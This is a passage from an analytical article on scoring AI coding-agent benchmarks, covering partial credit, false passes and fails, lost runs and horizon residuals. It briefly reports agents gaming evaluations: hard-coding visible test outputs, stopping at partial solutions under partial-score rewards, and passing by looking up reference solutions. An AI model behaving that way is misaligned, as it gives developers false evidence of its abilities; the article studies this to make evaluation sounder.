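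ProgramBench anticipates the objection and argues that an agent can discover any behavior in the tests by running the same command on the original program. It also reports an audit of all 200 tasks that found no test using an undocumented option or subcommand. If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. The first argument is also weak, because being able to run a command is little help to an agent that doesn't know the command exists.

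In his interview with Snorkel AI, Yang compared the complaints to those about SWE-bench, which some people also thought impossible when it came out. His comparison is a fair response to the complaint that the tasks are too hard, and the first passes soon after launch support it, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that some tasks may contain tests of behavior that agents had no fair chance to find.

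The post suggests giving important tests up to 100 times the weight of obscure ones. This would limit the damage from an unfair test, as any partial score does to some extent. But partial credit can also hide the unfairness, because an agent that scores 97% may have missed real requirements, or it may have done everything it could reasonably have known about.

### MirrorCode's approach

MirrorCode also requires a solution to pass every test, visible or hidden, but it gives agents more information than ProgramBench does. According to Epoch AI, each agent can run the original program and read its documentation, as on ProgramBench. It also gets example inputs and a tool that runs its code against the visible tests. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden.

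Agents do much better under these conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 produced its near-perfect version of gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The contrast may have explanations other than fairer tests. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, while ProgramBench allows six hours and 1,000 steps. But only 1.9% of ProgramBench runs reached the time limit, and Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per task. The agents had no visible tests, so they may have stopped because they had no clear sign that their programs were incomplete. The two benchmarks also use different programs, so their results can't show how much of ProgramBench's difficulty comes from unfair tests.

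### Agents that aim for the score

An agent could also exploit visible tests by storing their correct outputs in a table instead of writing a working program. On MirrorCode this gets no credit, because the table fails the hidden tests. If MirrorCode gave credit for the fraction of all tests passed, the same table would score about 66%. A partial score should therefore count only hidden tests.

The problem is more serious when developers train agents on partial scores. Vetto recommends program reconstruction for training because its many separate checks can reward an agent for progress even when it never finishes. This is an advantage because an agent that always scores zero has nothing to learn from. But the reward may also teach the agent to stop at a partial solution.

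Suppose an agent has completed six of ten equal stages and can see that its design will not support the rest. If it stops, it scores 0.6. If it rebuilds the program, it has a 40% chance of finishing everything and a 60% chance of running out of time with nothing that works. Rebuilding has an expected score of 0.4, so training on the partial score favors stopping, and the completion rate falls from 40% to zero. A bonus of more than 0.5 for finishing the whole task would give rebuilding the higher expected score. Extra weight on the final goal, which Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench uses on some tasks, also shifts the incentive toward rebuilding.

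### Checkpoints that assume one solution

A checkpoint can also be unfair if it requires one particular solution. In the online shop, the designers might check for a new database table called "addresses". An agent that stores the addresses as a list inside each customer's record would fail this check, even if every feature worked. ProgramBench largely avoids this by testing only what the finished program does. Agents may use any language or algorithm, and in half of the runs they chose a different language from the original.

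Researchers often use a language model to judge requirements that are difficult to test automatically. A judge can accept solutions that the benchmark's designers didn't think of, but it also makes mistakes. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes a method to limit these mistakes. One model turns the instructions and official tests for each task into a checklist, usually of about eight items. It is not given a reference solution, so that the checklist won't favor one approach. A second model then reads the log of a run and marks each item as satisfied, not satisfied or undecided. It must base its marks on evidence in the log, such as the output of a command, and not on the agent's own claims.

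The score is the share of decided items that the run satisfied. A run with three satisfied items and five undecided ones would score 100%, so the method also reports how many items the judge could decide.

In one example from Qin and colleagues, a data-analysis task, the log contained evidence for all nine items on the list, but the official grader rejected the file that the agent had saved. They handle such cases by adding the official result as another item, which here lowers the score from 100% to 90%. That score may still be too high from the point of view of a user who is left with a faulty file.

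They also checked how well the checklist scores separate official passes from official failures. The probability that a passing run scored higher than a failed one was 0.689, counting ties as half, where chance would give 0.5. For a judge that gave each run a single overall score, it was 0.619. In a sample of 96 runs, the checklist scores were also closer to human opinions of how much progress the agents had made. But 0.689 is still poor, because a complete checklist with a perfect judge would give 1 to every pass and less than 1 to every failure, making the probability close to 1. Judge-graded checklists are useful for finding where a run went wrong, but they are a weak substitute for tests of the finished work.

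The same caution applies to small changes in these scores. Qin and colleagues compared runs with and without written guidance for the agent. The official result stayed the same in 879 pairs, but the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. The guidance probably did not cause all of these changes, because two runs under identical conditions would also differ.

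Using more judges may not solve the problem. ProgramBench used nine judges to assess whether agents with internet access had cheated. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

### Starting from completed stages

An agent may have a low completion rate because it is weak at individual stages, or because it can manage each stage separately but fails to keep the whole project working. An ordinary partial score does not distinguish these causes, because a mistake at one stage often ruins the next.

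Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate them. Researchers divide a task into stages, each with its own test. They start the agent at each stage with all earlier stages correctly completed, and measure its chance $q_i$ of passing. Multiplying these chances gives a prediction for the whole task, which the researchers compare with the completion rate $P$ of the same agent working from beginning to end. The "horizon residual" is

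$$\log\frac{q_1q_2\cdots q_n}{P}$$

In their example, an agent passes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from correct code, so its predicted rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes 41% of full attempts, it fails as often as one would expect from four separate chances to fail. If it completes only 10%, something about the longer run has made the work harder, and the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it notices and corrects earlier mistakes.

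Benchmarks suggest that the effect can be large. In ChainSWE, agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures in the continuous runs, 318 were on bugs the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code, though some of these were probably luck. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages, but the best score in a continuous run was 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody has multiplied the separate stage scores to see how much of that drop ordinary accumulated failure would explain.

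The method has several weaknesses. Starting an agent from a completed stage shows it how someone else divided and solved the problem, a hint it wouldn't normally have. Separate stages may also add up to a larger budget than one continuous run. And the work supplied for a later stage may not match what the agent would have built. If the agent would have stored addresses inside customer records, its success at stages that start from an "addresses" table is weak evidence of how its own solution would have turned out. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different divisions of the task and trusting the result only if the sign of the residual stays the same.

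Measuring the residual precisely also takes many runs. By their approximate formula, with $k$ runs at each stage and $K$ full runs, its variance is

$$\sum_i\frac{1-q_i}{k\,q_i}+\frac{1-P}{K\,P}$$

For the four repairs, 20 runs at each stage and 20 full runs give a standard error of 0.71. The 95% interval for the residual is about 0.02 to 2.80, so even after 100 runs the prediction could be anywhere from barely above the true completion rate to 16 times as high. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only about two of the 20 succeed. Extra full runs are therefore more useful than extra stage runs, but they are also the most expensive. The method provides little information about why an agent fails if it almost never finishes.

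Even a clear residual would not identify the cause. On SWE-Marathon, for example, none of the 71 runs in which the agent had to compress its earlier history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Losing details in the compression may have caused the failures, but runs that are already going badly also tend to last longer and need compression more often. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the agent on the same stages with full, compressed and no history, with everything else unchanged.

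## Grading errors and lost runs

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in each run, but not for a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Repeating the experiment would repeat the mistake, so more runs would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

### How errors change a pass rate

A false pass is a wrong solution that the tests accept, and a false fail is a correct solution that they reject. Let $p$ be the share of runs that really solve their task, $f$ the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and $g$ the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The expected pass rate is then

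$$p_{\text{observed}}=p(1-f)+(1-p)\,g$$

If a grader fails 10% of correct solutions ($f$) and passes 30% of incorrect ones ($g$), an agent that solves 70% of tasks has an observed pass rate of 63% + 9% = 72%. This is close to the true rate because the errors nearly cancel, even though 16% of the runs got the wrong verdict. An agent that solves 60% of tasks would score 66%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. When both agents have the same error rates, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-f-g$, which is 0.6 here. Detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes nearly three times as many tasks.

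False passes distort scores most when agents solve very few tasks. An agent that solves 2% of its tasks will score about 7% if the tests accept 5% of wrong solutions. False fails matter more when agents solve most tasks, since a false-fail rate $f$ of 10% limits even a perfect agent to a score of 90%.

Ten models made 460 runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and none passed under strict grading. If the graders accepted 2% of wrong solutions, we would expect about nine passes. Strict grading therefore seems to produce few false passes on this benchmark, although weak models also rarely produce the nearly correct work that graders are most likely to accept by mistake. These results give no evidence about how often the graders reject correct solutions.

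### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the code change that originally fixed each issue. The developers who made that change wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that another programmer would make. In one task, the patched code has to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses only text passwords, so 25 agent-written patches passed it even though they would crash on a password stored as a number.

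Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to strengthen the tests. The model first wrote tests for relevant code that the old tests never ran, then wrote plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the old tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first to fifth place.

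Dong and colleagues calculated the share for each agent. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2%. An observed pass rate of 78% on 500 tasks has an interval of about ±3.6 points. Removing 17.7% of the passes lowers it to 64%, far outside that interval. (If there are no false fails, this corresponds to a $g$ of about 39%, because $g$ is a share of the wrong solutions and not of the passes.)

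The correction also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs whose scores had differed. About as many pairs switched places when Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random. The order of neighbors was mostly noise even before the correction, so the reversals don't show that better tests uncovered the true order. The correction did, however, cut the group of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 to five.

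The 64% is uncertain because stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected those tests. Dong and colleagues assume the corrected tests are right, so any remaining false fails would make the corrected scores too low.

A developer without stronger tests can check a random sample of passes by hand. If nine out of 50 are wrong, the estimated share of wrong passes is 18%, with a Wilson interval of 10% to 31%. A pass rate of 78% would then be corrected to between 54% and 70%, before allowing for any other uncertainty. Each agent needs its own sample, because the share differs between agents.

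In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited the logs of successful runs and found that some of them had passed by breaking the rules, such as by looking up the reference solution.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

In another SWE-bench Verified task, the agent must stop a date form from crashing when someone enters a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired function to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the issue. A fix that returns the date as entered, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

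Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for overly strict tests. They gave both models each task's description and tests, and flagged a task only if both predicted that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks that earlier audits or agent results had labeled, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the share rose steeply with the estimated time a human would need.

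| Time to fix | Tasks | Flagged | Pass rate, flagged tasks | Pass rate, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The pass rates are averages over the top 30 submissions. If the pattern extends to tasks that take days, false fails could be a serious problem for long-task benchmarks, since longer tasks leave more details unspecified. But most of these 45 tasks take a few hours or less, and someone who writes a benchmark from scratch can state the requirements more fully than a bug report does.

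Flagged tasks may have low pass rates because their tests are unfair or because the tasks are harder in other ways. To separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% then passed. Some loosened tests may also accept wrong patches, so they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed patches passed there. Overly strict tests probably explain much of the difference between the two rates, but not the whole 61%. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would raise the agents' scores by up to 12 points, which is an upper bound because some of those patches may be wrong.

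Both kinds of error often occur in the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. The faults include overly strict tests and tests that accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

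Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured what happens to scores when maintainers repair a benchmark. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, despite extensive checks before its release. In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. Twelve had stopped working properly because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed, and eight had problems with memory, time limits or other parts of the environment. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

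They then tested 19 agents on the old version and on the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows three of the largest changes.

| Task | Pass rate before | After | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% | Instruction, tests, environment and resource limits |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% | Reference data missing from the grader |

The first task is the clearest evidence of false fails, because nothing but its tests changed. The second task also got more time, memory and processors, so better grading explains only part of its rise. The third task's grading had been giving credit for wrong answers.

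Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.96. Grading errors that affect every agent similarly can therefore make scores badly wrong but leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Because of the repairs, scores from different versions are not comparable. Outside changes can also break a task between two evaluations of the same version, but researchers can often detect this by rerunning the reference solution before each evaluation.

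### Runs that never got a verdict

A run that ends without a usable result because the harness crashed or a server failed is missing data. In the comparison by Mehta and colleagues, the trained model lost 8 of its 74 runs on Terminal-Bench 3 because of harness problems and passed 8 of the other 66. Its pass rate is 12.1% if the lost runs are excluded and 10.8% if they are counted as failures.

| Lost runs | Passes | Pass rate | Wilson interval |
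|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 of 66 | 12.1% | 6.3% to 22.1% |
| Counted as failures | 8 of 74 | 10.8% | 5.6% to 19.9% |
| Counted as passes | 16 of 74 | 21.6% | 13.8% to 32.3% |

The last two rows give the worst and best possible cases. The difference between them always equals the share of lost runs, here 10.8 percentage points. The range from the lowest to the highest limit in the table, 5.6% to 32.3%, allows for both chance and any outcome of the lost runs.

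Leaving out lost runs assumes that they would have passed as often as the rest. This is reasonable if a power cut stopped them at random, but long runs have more time to crash and may be on harder tasks. If the agent caused the crash, for example by filling the disk, the run counts as a failure. The best remedy for an outside fault is to run the task again, under a rule fixed in advance that doesn't give an agent extra attempts after its own mistakes.

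A cautious researcher tests one agent's lead over another by counting the leader's lost runs as failures and the other agent's as passes. Mehta and colleagues took the first of these steps when they compared a trained model with its base model, which had passed one task. They counted the trained model's eight lost runs as failures, and its improvement was still significant (p = 0.016).

Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% of trials from one of their analyses because of infrastructure errors, so the score would be about 27 points higher if all the excluded trials had passed than if they had all failed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems, and the 23 missing tasks leave a range of 4.6 points.

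Even a few lost runs matter when passes are rare. Li and colleagues attribute 18 of the 660 failures they analyzed on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (about 3%) to harness errors. Those failures appear to come from 15 of the 17 models, which passed 30 of 690 runs (4.3%). If all 18 runs had passed, the rate would have been 7.0%.

### Time limits and hardware

A run that reaches its time limit does not count as lost, because the limit is part of the test. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% of the analyzed failures were runs still in progress when the 90-minute limit expired. Most were far from finished, with average partial scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, so a little more time would probably have added few passes. However, Hy3's runs averaged 176 minutes, which suggests that the limit differed between models.

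Much longer time limits can change a comparison. With GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 under the normal limits, but the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from finishing tasks faster, which matters to a user in a hurry, rather than from being able to solve more of them.

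Hardware has a smaller effect. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. With the recommended resources as a strict maximum, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the maximum cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the pass rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Counting lost runs as failures therefore introduced little error in this test.

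Beyond that point, extra resources made the tasks easier, since the agent could install large packages and run memory-hungry tests. With no resource limit, the pass rate was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the agents ran under documented, matching conditions.

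### Does partial credit soften grading errors?

With partial credit, wrongly rejecting one checkpoint lowers a solution's score instead of failing the whole task, but every wrongly accepted checkpoint raises the score. Suppose a task has 50 equally weighted checkpoints and grading errors are independent. In the first row below, the tests wrongly reject 1% of the checkpoints that a solution meets. In the other two rows, they wrongly accept 20% of the checkpoints it misses.

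| Checkpoints really met | Chance of a strict pass | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 61% instead of 100% | 99% instead of 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 0.03% instead of 0% | 92% instead of 90% |
| 10 of 50 | Almost 0% | 36% instead of 20% |

As in the dispute over ProgramBench, one incorrect test can make a perfect solution fail under strict grading, but here it lowers the partial score by only a fiftieth. The loss is larger when several tests depend on one requirement. In a task that Mehta and colleagues describe, an agent put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The instruction said where the functions belonged, but if it hadn't, a reasonable solution could have failed under strict grading or lost 12% of its partial score.

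Weak tests have the opposite effect. Under strict scoring, a faulty solution passes only if the tests miss every fault, but under partial credit each missed fault raises the score. At the 20% error rate in the table, a program that does nothing earns a partial score of 20%, and the gap between any two agents shrinks by a fifth. Subtracting the score of the untouched code removes much of this unearned credit. Neither strict nor partial scoring detects a fault when no test checks the requirement, as with the numeric passwords.

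Partial credit doesn't narrow the range for lost runs either, since an unfinished run could have ended with any score from 0 to 1. If the harness saved the container before the crash, the grader can score the saved work. The agent would usually have scored at least that much by the end, unless it would have broken its own work later.
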